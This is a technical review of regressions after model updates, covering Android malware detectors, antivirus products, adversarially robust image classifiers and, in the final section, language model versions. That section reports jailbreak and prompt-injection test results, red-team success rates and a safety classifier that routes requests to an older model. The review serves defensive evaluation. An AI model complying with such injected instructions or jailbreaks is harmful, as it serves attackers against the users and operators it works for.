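Two of the three datasets Ghiani and colleagues used contain Android apps collected over several years. ELSA has 67,500 legitimate apps and 7,500 malicious ones from 2017 to 2019, and TESSERACT has about 237,000 apps from 2014 to 2018. They updated the detectors in three-month steps, using 80% of each period's apps for training and 20% for testing. The main detector is a small neural network that takes as input whether an app has each of several thousand characteristics.

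They labelled an app malicious if at least ten VirusTotal engines flagged it (four for TESSERACT) and legitimate if none did. They discarded the apps in between, which probably makes the test easier than real use, where a detector also has to judge ambiguous apps.

After each update, they compared the new detector with its predecessor using two flip rates. The backward rate is an average over test sets from the first period to the current one. The forward rate covers the current period and all later ones, so it includes future malware that the old detector catches and the new one misses. The table gives flip rates for malware, in percent.

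| Training method | ELSA, backward | ELSA, forward | TESSERACT, backward | TESSERACT, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data so far | 1.16 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| New data only | 3.17 | 3.08 | 2.92 | 2.09 |
| Replay | 2.76 | 2.59 | 2.28 | 1.82 |
| EWC | 3.38 | 3.12 | 2.93 | 2.11 |
| SI | 3.40 | 3.06 | 2.92 | 2.14 |
| A-GEM | 3.46 | 3.03 | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| LwF | 1.48 | 1.36 | 1.87 | 1.01 |
| PCT | 1.05 | 0.84 | 1.75 | 0.76 |
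| SI with PCT | 1.19 | 0.90 | 1.75 | 0.79 |
| A-GEM with PCT | 1.76 | 1.33 | 2.51 | 1.01 |

On past ELSA data, adding PCT cut the flip rate by 65% for SI and 49% for A-GEM. The improvement for A-GEM on past TESSERACT data was less certain. The flip rate fell from 2.83% to 2.51%, but the second figure has a standard deviation of 3.61 percentage points.

EWC and SI alone did no better than training on new data only. Ghiani and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001, so the penalty may have been too weak to matter, which would explain why SI with PCT performed about the same as PCT alone. EWC and SI may also be a poor fit for malware. *Adapter-Based Few-Shot Continual Learning for Malicious Packet Recognition* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation by Rahman and colleagues in which many continual learning methods failed to prevent forgetting on malware data.

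Ordinary distillation accounts for most of PCT's benefit. Compared with training on new data only, LwF, which uses ordinary distillation, achieved 80% of PCT's reduction in backward flips on ELSA and 90% on TESSERACT. On TESSERACT it also detected 84.6% of malware, against 81.3% for PCT. The two methods use different distances between outputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of $\beta$, the extra weight PCT gives to samples the old model classified correctly. However, when Ghiani and colleagues varied both of PCT's weights, $\beta$ mattered less when $\alpha$ was high.

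Training on all the data so far gave about as few flips as PCT on past ELSA data and far fewer on TESSERACT. It also caught more malware on both. Full retraining therefore looks like the better choice for a developer who has enough storage and computing power. Storing even some old data helps, since enlarging the replay memory to as many as 1,000 apps cut flips by nearly half with little effect on detection.

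A linear detector had more flips than the neural network. With SI and features describing how an app uses Android's programming interfaces, PCT reduced the linear detector's flip rate from 6.44% to 1.87%. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malware caught), rose from 82.09% to 85.19%.

The flip rate was lower for legitimate apps than for malware, at 0.49% with SI and 0.13% with PCT on past ELSA data. But legitimate apps outnumber malware nine to one in ELSA, so an update with SI caused about 4.4 new false alarms and 3.4 new misses per 1,000 apps. An update with PCT caused about 1.2 of each.

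### How much lower recall could explain

A detector that catches less malware has fewer correct detections to lose in an update. A detector that never flags anything has no negative flips on malware, and neither does one that is never updated.

In their introduction, Ghiani and colleagues describe the rates as shares of "previously detected malware", but their formula divides by all test samples of a class, including malware that the old detector missed. Dividing the rates by recall gives an approximate share of previously detected malware. For SI on past ELSA data, PCT lowers this share from 4.1% to 1.4%, so the improvement remains.

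The correction matters more for a convolutional network that reads the sequence of instructions in an app's code. Compared with training on new data only, PCT lowered this detector's flip rate from 7.08% to 3.35%, but it also lowered recall from 76.33% to 63.90%. As shares of previously detected malware, the flip rates are about 9.3% and 5.2%, a reduction of 43% instead of 53%.

This correction assumes that the malware missed only by the detector with PCT was as likely to flip as any other malware. It may have been more likely to flip, since samples close to the decision boundary are both easy to miss and easy to flip. At worst, all of it would have flipped without PCT. The table gives the share of the reduction in flips that lower recall would explain under each assumption, assuming the detector with PCT catches a subset of what the detector without it catches.

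| Detector and test data | Malware flips | Recall | Explained if lost detections were typical | Explained if all would have flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI, ELSA, backward | 3.40% to 1.19% | 83.87% to 83.09% | 1% | 35% |
| A-GEM, ELSA, backward | 3.46% to 1.76% | 83.49% to 81.96% | 4% | 90% |
| SI, TESSERACT, backward | 2.92% to 1.75% | 85.01% to 81.18% | 11% | 100% |
| Convolutional network, ELSA | 7.08% to 3.35% | 76.33% to 63.90% | 31% | 100% |

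The result for SI on ELSA is convincing because most of the reduction remains even in the worst case. For the convolutional network, lower recall explains a sizeable part of the reduction and could explain all of it. Ghiani and colleagues could narrow the range by counting flips only on malware that both old detectors caught, or by adjusting the alarm thresholds so that both detectors have the same recall.

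The convolutional network's drop in recall is large compared with its gain in stability. Out of 100 malware samples, PCT prevents about four new misses per update, but the detector misses about 12 more samples at any given time. The average precision and recall imply that false alarms also fell, from roughly 12 to 5 per 1,000 apps, so PCT seems to have made the detector less likely to flag any app, malicious or not. Lowering its alarm threshold might recover some of the lost detections.

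Recall on future data also fell. For SI on TESSERACT, it dropped from 70.64% to 61.98% with PCT, which suggests that staying close to the old model makes it harder to adapt to new malware. Ghiani and colleagues conclude that reducing flips is most worthwhile when the return of an old threat would be very damaging, and less so when malware quickly becomes obsolete.

They did not attack the detectors and left RCAT for future work. PCT made most image classifiers easier to attack, so its effect on deliberately modified malware needs a separate test.

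### Adding malware families

The third dataset, AZ-Class, sets the harder task of identifying which of 100 families a malicious app belongs to. The detector starts with ten families and learns ten more at each step. The order is random, so this experiment does not reproduce how malware evolved. Ghiani and colleagues measured flips only on families that the previous version was trained on.

| Strategy | Flip rate without PCT | Flip rate with PCT | Accuracy without PCT | Accuracy with PCT |
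|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 7.74% | 7.19% | 77.70% | 77.00% |
| LwF and replay | 5.21% | 4.89% | 77.00% | 78.56% |
| EWC and replay | 9.68% | 7.51% | 73.09% | 77.98% |
| SI and replay | 9.76% | 7.42% | 72.46% | 78.12% |
| A-GEM | 18.94% | 18.87% | 51.43% | 52.04% |

PCT removed at most about a quarter of the flips here, so the abstract's claim that it "effectively halves regression across different CL scenarios" is too broad. Lower accuracy can't explain the drop in flips for EWC and SI, though, because accuracy rose by about five points for both.

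The higher flip rates fit the observation by Ricci and colleagues that negative flips are most likely when an update adds classes. PCT's extra weight $\beta$ also applies to fewer examples. The old model cannot correctly classify an app from a family it has never seen, so $\beta$ applies only to the stored examples, of which there are at most 1,000. On the new families, the $\alpha$ term still pulls the detector towards the old model's outputs, which are all wrong. Training on all the data so far gave a flip rate of only 1.52% and an accuracy of 90.81%.

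### Retraining a Windows detector

The security company FireEye found the same problem in Windows malware detection. In *Churning Out Machine Learning Models*, Krisiloff (2019) trained a detector made of 1,000 decision trees on files from January to August 2017. He ran it on files from September and October, added the ones it misclassified to the training data, and retrained it. On files from November and December, accuracy rose from 99.10% to 99.33%, but the new detector made 246 mistakes that the old one had not.

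The new mistakes made up 0.12% of the test files. The new detector's error rate was 0.67%, so about 18% of its mistakes were new. The rates also imply that it corrected roughly 700 old mistakes.

Krisiloff tried two ways to reduce the new mistakes. The first kept the original trees and trained 100 more on top of them. This cut new mistakes to 113 files, or 0.05%, and accuracy was 99.34%. The updated detector also corrected 84% of the old detector's mistakes from September and October, though it had been trained on those files. The method works only if the old and new detectors use the same features.

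Krisiloff's second method was to retrain the detector from scratch, giving less weight to examples the old detector had misclassified. New mistakes fell to 0.09%, and accuracy rose to 99.38%. This is surprising because reweighting did little for Yan and colleagues on ImageNet and made results worse on iNaturalist. Krisiloff suggests that some of the misclassified examples had wrong labels, so reducing their weight also reduced the noise in the training data. He did not test this.

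Wrong labels, if common, also affect the flip count. When the old detector's prediction matched a wrong label and the new detector classifies the file correctly, the change counts as a negative flip, and PCT gives extra weight to preserving the old mistake. If both detectors classify a mislabelled file correctly, the result counts as neither a flip nor a success. Ghiani and colleagues acknowledge that they assume clean labels.

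An update can cause problems even without a flip. Krisiloff describes a hypothetical system that raises an alarm if the model puts the probability that a web address is malicious above 90%, or above 50% if the address is also on a blacklist. If retraining raises the scores of all .com addresses, someone may have to readjust both thresholds. Companies also keep lists of exceptions for a model's known mistakes, and new mistakes can make these lists outdated.

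### Antivirus products in use

Commercial antivirus products also stop detecting malware they previously detected. In *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses*, Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues (2020) collected new Windows malware from Brazil and from a worldwide repository, then scanned each file on VirusTotal every day for 30 days. Every product lost some detections, and more than half of the files lost a detection from at least one product. Between days 11 and 12, users became vulnerable to 4% of the worldwide samples.

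Most losses were temporary. For over 90% of the affected files, the share of products detecting them on day 30 was at least as high as on any earlier day. But Botacin and colleagues excluded files that no product detected on the last day, so the true recovery rate may be lower.

*A Study of the Relationship Between Antivirus Regressions and Label Changes* (Gashi, Sobesto et al., 2014) followed 2,185 malware samples through 46 antivirus products for 135 days. Forty products regressed at least once, but the number of regressions varied enormously between them. MicroWorld-eScan had 21,494 regressions on 2,023 files, an average of more than ten per file, so it must have switched repeatedly between detecting and missing the same files.

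These studies show what users may experience, but they do not isolate the effect of retraining a machine-learning model. Antivirus products combine such models with signatures and hand-written rules, any of which can change. Gashi and colleagues suggest that a vendor may delete a signature because it caused false alarms, or merge several signatures into a more general rule to speed up scanning. The versions on VirusTotal can also differ from those on customers' computers. Botacin and colleagues ran some products locally to confirm their results. Gashi and colleagues note that another part of a product might still catch malware that its signature engine no longer detects.

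Botacin and colleagues suggest that home users should give regressions more weight, because these users are more likely to face the same well-known malware over time. They expect companies to care more about how quickly a product detects new threats. Of the three products they compared in detail, the one with the fewest regressions was not the quickest to detect new malware.

Gashi and colleagues recommend that vendors run regression tests before releasing an update, to check that it still detects known malware. Six of the products in their study had no regressions. One of them, Comodo, also had the lowest rate of missed malware, at 0.017%, so frequent signature updates can add new detections without losing old ones.

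## Updating a model against new kinds of attack

A developer may also update a robust classifier when researchers discover a new kind of attack. Fine-tuning the model to resist the new attack can weaken it against the kinds it already resisted.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues study such updates in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025). One of their CIFAR-10 classifiers had 69.70% accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks, which limit the Euclidean length of the change to an image, but only 2.08% under StAdv, which shifts an image's pixels slightly. Fine-tuning on StAdv raised accuracy under StAdv to 54.50% but lowered accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks to 45.45%. The update therefore caused robustness negative flips under $\ell_2$ attacks on at least 24.25% of the test images, more than a third of those the old model had classified correctly under these attacks.

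### A growing set of known attacks

The setting, called continual adaptive robustness, comes from a 2024 position paper, *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*. It argues that research on robustness treats a deployed model as fixed and gives no guidance on what to do once an attack succeeds. In the new setting, the developer learns of attack types one at a time. If $K(t)$ is the set of attacks known at time $t$, the union robust loss is

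$$L_{\cup}(f,t)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{P\in K(t)} L\big(y,f(P(x))\big)\Big],$$

where $P(x)$ is the altered input that attack $P$ finds against $f$. Each input contributes the loss from whichever known attack does worst damage to it. Union accuracy is the share of inputs on which every known attack fails. If a model has 60% accuracy under each of two attacks, its union accuracy can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

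The developer sets two tolerances for this loss, $\delta_{\text{known}}$ and a larger $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$, and a grace period $\Delta t$. The loss may be as high as $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ for a time $\Delta t$ after an attack is discovered, but must otherwise be at most $\delta_{\text{known}}$. Retraining from scratch on all known attacks is slow, so it needs a long grace period. Keeping one model that resists unfamiliar attacks fairly well needs no updates but requires looser tolerances. Fine-tuning is a compromise between the two.

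The union loss of an unchanged model cannot fall as $K(t)$ grows. Any rise comes from attacks that the model was already vulnerable to before anyone knew of them, so it is not a regression.

Related work sometimes uses "new attack" to mean a new method of finding adversarial examples. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025), for example, uses a sequence of attacks that includes FGSM and Square Attack, and it too finds that defences against past attacks weaken as training continues. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where the developer has only a few adversarial examples of each new attack.

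### Bounding the gap between two attacks

Let $B_1(x)$ and $B_2(x)$ be the altered inputs that two attacks allow, and let $L_1(f)$ and $L_2(f)$ be the model's expected losses under them, with $L_1$ the larger. The main theorem of Dai and colleagues bounds the difference by how far the attacks can move the logits. With probability at least $1-\rho$ over $n$ random examples,

$$L_1(f)-L_2(f)\le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in B_1(x_i)}\|f(x')-f(x_i)\|_2+\max_{x'\in B_2(x_i)}\|f(x')-f(x_i)\|_2\Big)+D.$$

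Here $M_1$ is the most the loss can change when the logits move by one unit ($\sqrt2$ for cross-entropy). The term $D=M_2\sqrt{\ln(2/\rho)/(2n)}$ allows for sampling error, where $M_2$ is the largest possible loss.

The proof has three steps:

1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average difference between the two losses on the $n$ examples is close to the expected difference.
2. On each example, the two losses differ by at most $M_1$ times the distance between the logits at the two altered inputs.
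3. Going from one altered input's logits to the other's by way of the clean input's logits can't be shorter than going directly, so that distance is at most the sum of the two distances in the bound.

The first step of the proof makes $D$ half as large as it should be, because the difference between two losses can range from $-M_2$ to $M_2$, twice the width that the proof uses. With 50,000 examples and $\rho=0.05$, correcting this raises $D$ from about $0.006M_2$ to $0.012M_2$, which hardly matters. The theorem also needs a loss that is bounded and changes gradually with the logits. Dai and colleagues note that cross-entropy is unbounded and point to the zero-one loss instead, but that loss jumps at the decision boundary. Capped cross-entropy would meet both conditions.

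The bound suggests penalising the distances directly. Adversarial $\ell_2$ regularisation (ALR) adds the following term to the adversarial training loss, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$R(f)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'\in B(x_i)}\|f(x')-f(x_i)\|_2,$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples and $B$ belongs to the attack in use at that point in training. During initial training, the developer can penalise only the distance for the attack already known. TRADES has a similar term but measures the distance with the KL divergence.

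A small gap doesn't mean that either loss is low. A model that returns the same logits for every input has no gap, but it is right only 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. A corollary is more useful, because it shows that the union loss under both attacks exceeds the clean loss by at most the same bound. Low clean loss and small logit movements together therefore imply low union loss.

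Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory concerns two attacks on a single model, while forgetting concerns one attack on two models. If $L_1$ is now the error under the old attack and $L_2$ the error under the new one, the loss of robustness splits into two parts:

$$L_1(f^{\text{new}})-L_1(f^{\text{old}})=\big[L_1(f^{\text{new}})-L_2(f^{\text{new}})\big]+\big[L_2(f^{\text{new}})-L_1(f^{\text{old}})\big].$$

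The theorem is about the first bracket only. For the update at the start of this section, the published accuracies give these values, in percentage points:

| | Without ALR | With ALR |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in error under $\ell_2$ attacks | 24.25 | 7.62 |
| First bracket (gap between attacks) | 9.05 | −0.72 |
| Second bracket | 15.20 | 8.34 |

ALR removed the gap, but it also reduced the second bracket by nearly as much, which the theorem doesn't explain. In a separate fine-tuning run, the gap between union and clean loss grew both with and without ALR. The union loss rose without ALR. With ALR, both losses fell, but the clean loss fell faster, so the gap can grow even while a model improves.

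### Replaying earlier attacks

In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues first trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist $\ell_2$ attacks. They then introduced StAdv, $\ell_\infty$ attacks and ReColor (which shifts an image's colours) one at a time, fine-tuning the network for ten epochs after each.

They compared three ways of choosing the attack during fine-tuning. The simplest uses only the newest attack. Sampled replay, which Croce and Hein proposed in 2022, picks one known attack for each batch, with probability proportional to the model's recent error under it. If the errors are 30% under $\ell_2$ and 60% under StAdv, two thirds of the batches use StAdv. The third way runs every known attack on each image and trains on the worst result. The table gives the accuracies in percent after the last update and the hours that update took.

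| Fine-tuning | Clean | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | $\ell_\infty$ | ReColor | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack | 90.41 | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 2.49 | 3.11 |
| Newest attack, ALR | 90.45 | 61.58 | 25.77 | 27.43 | 69.26 | 19.20 | 4.24 |
| Sampled replay | 86.64 | 68.76 | 44.81 | 36.02 | 68.05 | 29.44 | 2.34 |
| Sampled replay, ALR | 87.62 | 68.14 | 58.50 | 36.39 | 72.35 | 34.92 | 3.35 |
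| Every attack | 83.64 | 66.21 | 57.53 | 37.77 | 69.32 | 36.02 | 8.45 |

Replay matters most, since without it the model lost almost all its resistance to StAdv two updates after learning it. The paper's main result is that adding ALR to sampled replay raised union accuracy by 5.48 points. Running every attack instead of sampling them, without ALR, gave slightly higher accuracy still, but the last update took two and a half times as long.

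Most of the 5.48 points come from attacks other than $\ell_\infty$. Without ALR, 6.58% of the images resisted $\ell_\infty$ attacks but fell to another attack (36.02% minus 29.44%). With ALR, only 1.47% did. Much of this improvement probably comes from StAdv, where accuracy rose by 13.69 points. Dai and colleagues tested $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ robustness with AutoAttack but used a single 20-step search for StAdv and ReColor. If ALR makes that search less effective, some of the gain does not reflect real robustness. Testing with a stronger version of StAdv would help check this.

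The gain also depends on the dataset and on which attack comes first. The next table shows final union accuracy (%) for two orders of the same four attacks. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and first attack | Sampled replay | Sampled replay, ALR | Every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 29.44 | 34.92 | 36.02 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 37.23 | 38.24 | 41.48 |
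| ImageNette, $\ell_2$ | 36.31 | 42.62 | 41.40 |
| ImageNette, $\ell_\infty$ | 50.55 | 51.95 | 54.19 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ | 10.57 | 8.11 | 14.55 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 15.83 | 15.96 | 18.61 |

On all three datasets, the sequence that starts with $\ell_\infty$ does better without ALR than the sequence that starts with $\ell_2$ does with it. A developer who already knows several attacks might therefore gain more from choosing the right one to start with than from using ALR. On CIFAR-100, ALR made little difference or did harm. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of resisting several attacks on that dataset.

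A separate experiment on ImageNette applied ALR only during fine-tuning, for 144 pairs of an initial and a new attack. Union accuracy rose for most pairs. The paper's summary gives a maximum gain of 7.85 points, for a model trained first against $\ell_2$ and then against Snow, which adds simulated snow, but the detailed results include a gain of 8.66 points for another pair. Both figures are extremes, so they are not a good guide to a typical update. Accuracy under the initial attack rose for some pairs and fell for others, and it generally fell when the new attack was $\ell_\infty$, so ALR during fine-tuning doesn't reliably protect the model's existing robustness.

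ALR can also reduce clean accuracy. The 144 pairs show a clear tradeoff. On CIFAR-100 with $\ell_\infty$ first, final clean accuracy was 57.56% with ALR and 62.44% without it. In the main CIFAR-10 sequence, ALR lowered clean accuracy from 91.17% to 89.43% in initial training but raised the final model's clean accuracy by about one percentage point.

### Drift away from earlier robustness

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, attribute forgetting to how far the parameters move. They fine-tuned an $\ell_\infty$-robust CIFAR-10 network on one attack type after another, for three epochs each. Training on $\ell_p$ attacks improved robustness to most of the other types, such as blur and fog, but training on most of those types tended to reduce $\ell_p$ robustness. Summed over all pairs of attacks, the decreases in robustness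 were larger than the increases.

Their analysis approximates how the average loss under two attacks changes when training on one of them moves the parameters by $\Delta\theta$. The average does not rise as long as

$$\|\Delta\theta\|<\frac{2\,\|g\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the average loss, $\psi$ is the angle (below 90°) between $g$ and the gradient for the attack in training, and $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how sharply the average loss curves. With $\|g\|=1$, $\cos\psi=0.5$ and $\lambda_{\max}=10$, the limit is 0.1. Because the condition protects only the average, robustness to the older attack can still fall within the limit if robustness to the newer one improves enough.

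Fine-tuning on a mix of attack types prevents much of the damage, and how they are mixed matters less. On CIFAR-10 with 21 attack types, Wang and colleagues raised weighted average robust accuracy from 33.51% to 51.79% by favouring attacks whose recent use had lowered the losses most. Cycling through the attacks in a fixed order reached 51.23%.

### Counting flips by input

The ALR penalty compares a model's logits on an altered input with the same model's logits on the clean input. The old model supplies the starting parameters but does not appear in the loss, so the penalty can stay the same when an update loses robustness on one image and gains it on a similar one. RCAT instead compares the new model's logits with the old model's on the same altered input, wherever the old model is right. One could add RCAT's old-model term to sampled replay, using whichever attack the batch uses, but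 Angioni and colleagues test RCAT with only one attack type.

No one seems to have counted robustness negative flips in updates that add a new attack type. Published accuracies give only loose bounds on the rate. When sampled replay added $\ell_\infty$ attacks to the CIFAR-10 model, accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks rose from 57.88% to 67.30%, which is consistent with any negative flip rate from zero to 32.70%.

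Wang and Ding (2025) report the closest measurement in *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training*. They divided a single adversarial training run into five stages, stored the adversarial examples that the network classified correctly in each stage, and tested the finished network on them. With $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, it misclassified 10.03% of the stored examples on average. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, it misclassified 24.38%.

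Stored examples can miss new weaknesses, and each test covers only one attack type and one training run. Some of the losses may be short-lived fluctuations, because on CIFAR-10 the network misclassified 9.79% of the examples from the last stage, more than the 8.57% from the second. As a remedy, Wang and Ding distil earlier stages of the network into later ones, giving more weight to examples where the earlier stage assigned a high probability to the correct class. This weighting resembles the extra weight in PCT and RCAT.

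A proper count would need a separate negative flip rate for each attack type known before the update. Counting flips under the union of old and new attacks would miss most of the lost robustness. The $\ell_2$-trained CIFAR-10 model resisted StAdv on only 2.08% of the images, so at most 2.08% could flip under the union of the two attacks. But fine-tuning on StAdv made the model lose its robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks on at least 24.25% of the images.

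## Version updates of language models

Unlike a classifier, which picks a label from a fixed list, a language model writes text, and attackers target it through the text it reads. An attacker may phrase a harmful request so that the model doesn't refuse it (a jailbreak), or hide an instruction in a web page or email that the model processes for someone else (prompt injection). A security flip, the counterpart of a robustness negative flip, is a harmful request or injected instruction that the new version follows but the old one did not.

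Researchers have counted negative flips on ordinary tasks, and some developers publish average security results for successive versions of a language model. But no one seems to have published a prompt-by-prompt count of security flips between two versions.

### Flips on questions, mathematics and code

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* compares successive versions of openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It tests them on multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). Each model always chose the most probable next word, so a rerun should give the same answers. The table gives the percentage of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong.

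| Test | Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Qwen 2 to 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29.3 | 29.1 | 28.3 | 27.4 | 24.7 |
| GPQA | 41.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| GSM8K | 2.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| MATH | 5.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 | 6.1 | 17.7 |
| HumanEval | 12.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 10.4 | 25.4 |
| MBPP | 13.5 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 11.7 | 12.9 |

Average accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. The new Mistral model wrongly answered 248 of the 449 MATH problems that its predecessor had answered correctly, yet its accuracy was 1.8 points higher.

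Lucky guesses probably inflate the GPQA rates. The models' accuracy there was close to the 25% that guessing would give. If both versions guess independently, the new one misses 75% of the questions that the old one guessed correctly.

The study also looked for warning signs that a particular answer had flipped. It scored each sign by the chance that it ranks a random flip above a random answer that stayed correct, so 50% is no better than guessing. The new model's confidence scored 82% to 85% on MMLU-Pro, 57% to 68% on MATH, and 42% to 80% on code. The proposed hypothesis is that a multiple-choice answer is a single decision, whereas a program written fluently and confidently can fail because of one bad line.

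Comparing the two versions' predictions of each next word in an answer often helped with code and harder mathematics, but not reliably. On HumanEval, one such comparison raised the score by 34 points for the Gemma update and lowered it by 14 for the Mistral update. Each HumanEval result is based on only 10 to 17 flips, so some of the variation is probably noise.

One measure, the change in the probabilities of the answer options, scored 94% to 100% on the MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, where every change of answer is a flip. On all the questions, where many changes are corrections, it scored between 67% and 77%. An operator who doesn't know the right answers faces this harder task.

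In 2024, researchers at Apple proposed *MUSCLE*, which reduces negative flips between two versions of a language model by training a small add-on called a compatibility adapter.

### Flips in retrieval

Many systems give a language model documents to read before it answers, and replacing the retriever that finds them can cause flips even if the language model stays the same. *RAGFlip* starts from BM25, a long-established method that matches words, and replaces it with three neural retrievers. It counts a query as a success if at least one relevant passage is among the top $k$ results.

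On the 3,452 test queries in Natural Questions, replacing BM25 with the retriever E5 raised successes at $k=10$ from 1,600 to 2,959. E5 fixed 1,422 queries and broke 63, or 3.9% of BM25's successes. At $k=1$, it broke 28.6% of BM25's successes, and this share ranged from 8.6% to 37.5% across all three retrievers and three datasets.

The share of successes lost also depends on how success is defined. On HotpotQA, where questions require several passages, the retrievers that replaced BM25 lost 1.9% to 2.4% of its successes at $k=10$ when success meant finding at least one relevant passage, but 12.3% to 17.3% when it meant finding all of them.

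As a baseline, *RAGFlip* also slightly changed one of BM25's settings, which broke 20 to 23 of the 1,600 successes on Natural Questions, compared with 63 to 97 for the three neural retrievers. Merging BM25's ranking with that of BGE, one of the three, cut BGE's broken queries from 97 to 23 but also cut the net gain from 1,177 queries to 873. On HotpotQA, alternating between BM25's ranking and the replacement's reduced broken queries and increased the net gain for every replacement.

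None of these queries came from an attacker. A new retriever could still cause a security flip by fetching a malicious page that the old retriever had ranked too low to pass to the language model.

### Why security flips are harder to count

Language models usually choose each word at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful prompts once to each of two versions, and each version has a 3% chance of complying with any given prompt. The tester will see about 29 security flips even though the probability of compliance has not changed. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticises evaluations that rely on attack success rates alone, partly because these rates ignore whether an attack works repeatedly.

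Repeated sampling helps, but detecting rare failures takes many samples. Even if a model refuses a prompt 20 times in a row, its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. A tester therefore has to choose a compliance rate below which a version counts as resistant.

Testers usually also rely on other language models to judge whether a reply is harmful. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had five models judge the same 6,840 suspected failures. The share rated harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%, depending on the judge. Changing the number of judges who had to agree changed which of two Claude models looked more robust. Using different judges for the old and new versions of a model would create many false flips.

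The third difficulty is that prompts have no perturbation budget. An attack on an image has to stay inside $B(x)$, but an attacker can rewrite a prompt completely and keep trying, so whether a version resists depends on the attacker's skill and number of attempts. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the security company Gray Swan tested prompt injection in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario, using two versions of an automated attacker. The table compares Fable 5.1 with Claude Opus 5, the model Anthropic had released just before it, both without the safeguards specific to prompt injection.

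| Attacker | Opus 5: successful attempts | Fable 5.1: successful attempts | Opus 5: scenarios breached | Fable 5.1: scenarios breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 2.68% | 9.26% | 27 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Stronger | 90.93% | 56.87% | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |

Under the earlier attacker, switching from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 raises the number of breached scenarios by four, so at least four scenarios have security flips. Under the stronger attacker, Opus 5 was already breached in every scenario, so no flips are possible at the scenario level.

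The comparison is also between systems, because a safety classifier sends requests that look like cyberattacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the earlier attacker's test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, compared with 57% of those meant for Opus 5. No attack succeeded on the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Falling back to an older model can therefore bring back its weaknesses, even when the fallback is a safety measure.

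### Security results from developers

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, as were Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The table shows how often versions 5 and 5.1 failed in Anthropic's tests. The first, third and fourth rows compare the Mythos models, and the others compare the Fable models. The last two rows show results without the safeguards specific to prompt injection.

| Test | Version 5 | Version 5.1 |
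|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, no system prompt | 2.91% | 5.33% |
| Harmful requests on the claude.ai website | 0.46% | 0.47% |
| Malicious coding requests | 9.3% | 9.7% |
| Malicious tasks on a computer | 14.29% | 14.29% |
| Prompt injection while browsing | 6.04% | 2.64% |
| Prompt injection while using a computer | 2.50% | 0.07% |

In the first row, the failure rate rose by 2.42 points, well beyond the stated margins of error. As with average robust error, a rise of that size means that at least 2.42% of the replies went from harmless to harmful. Most of the gap between 5.1 and Opus 5, which failed 3.66% of the time, came from requests about illegal drugs. The model often refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. Anthropic graded such replies strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use, so a more lenient judge would have found fewer flips.

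The increase almost disappears on claude.ai, where the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator to the model) includes safety guidance. A developer who builds on the model without such guidance could encounter flips that users of the website don't.

The average failure rate can stay the same after an update even if the new version fails on tasks the old one handled safely. In the test of malicious computer tasks, a failure rate of 14.29% corresponds to 16 of the 112 tasks. If two versions with this rate each attempted every task once, switching between them could cause anywhere from zero to 16 security flips. Opus 5's failure rate corresponds to only seven tasks and Mythos 5.1's to 16, so switching from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1 must cause at least nine flips.

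Anthropic describes some results as regressions. In longer conversations without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it also reported "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and it largely corrected them through the website's system prompt. Without a system prompt, the next version's score for appropriate responses in these conversations rose from 54% to 60%, but each figure has a margin of error of 14 points.

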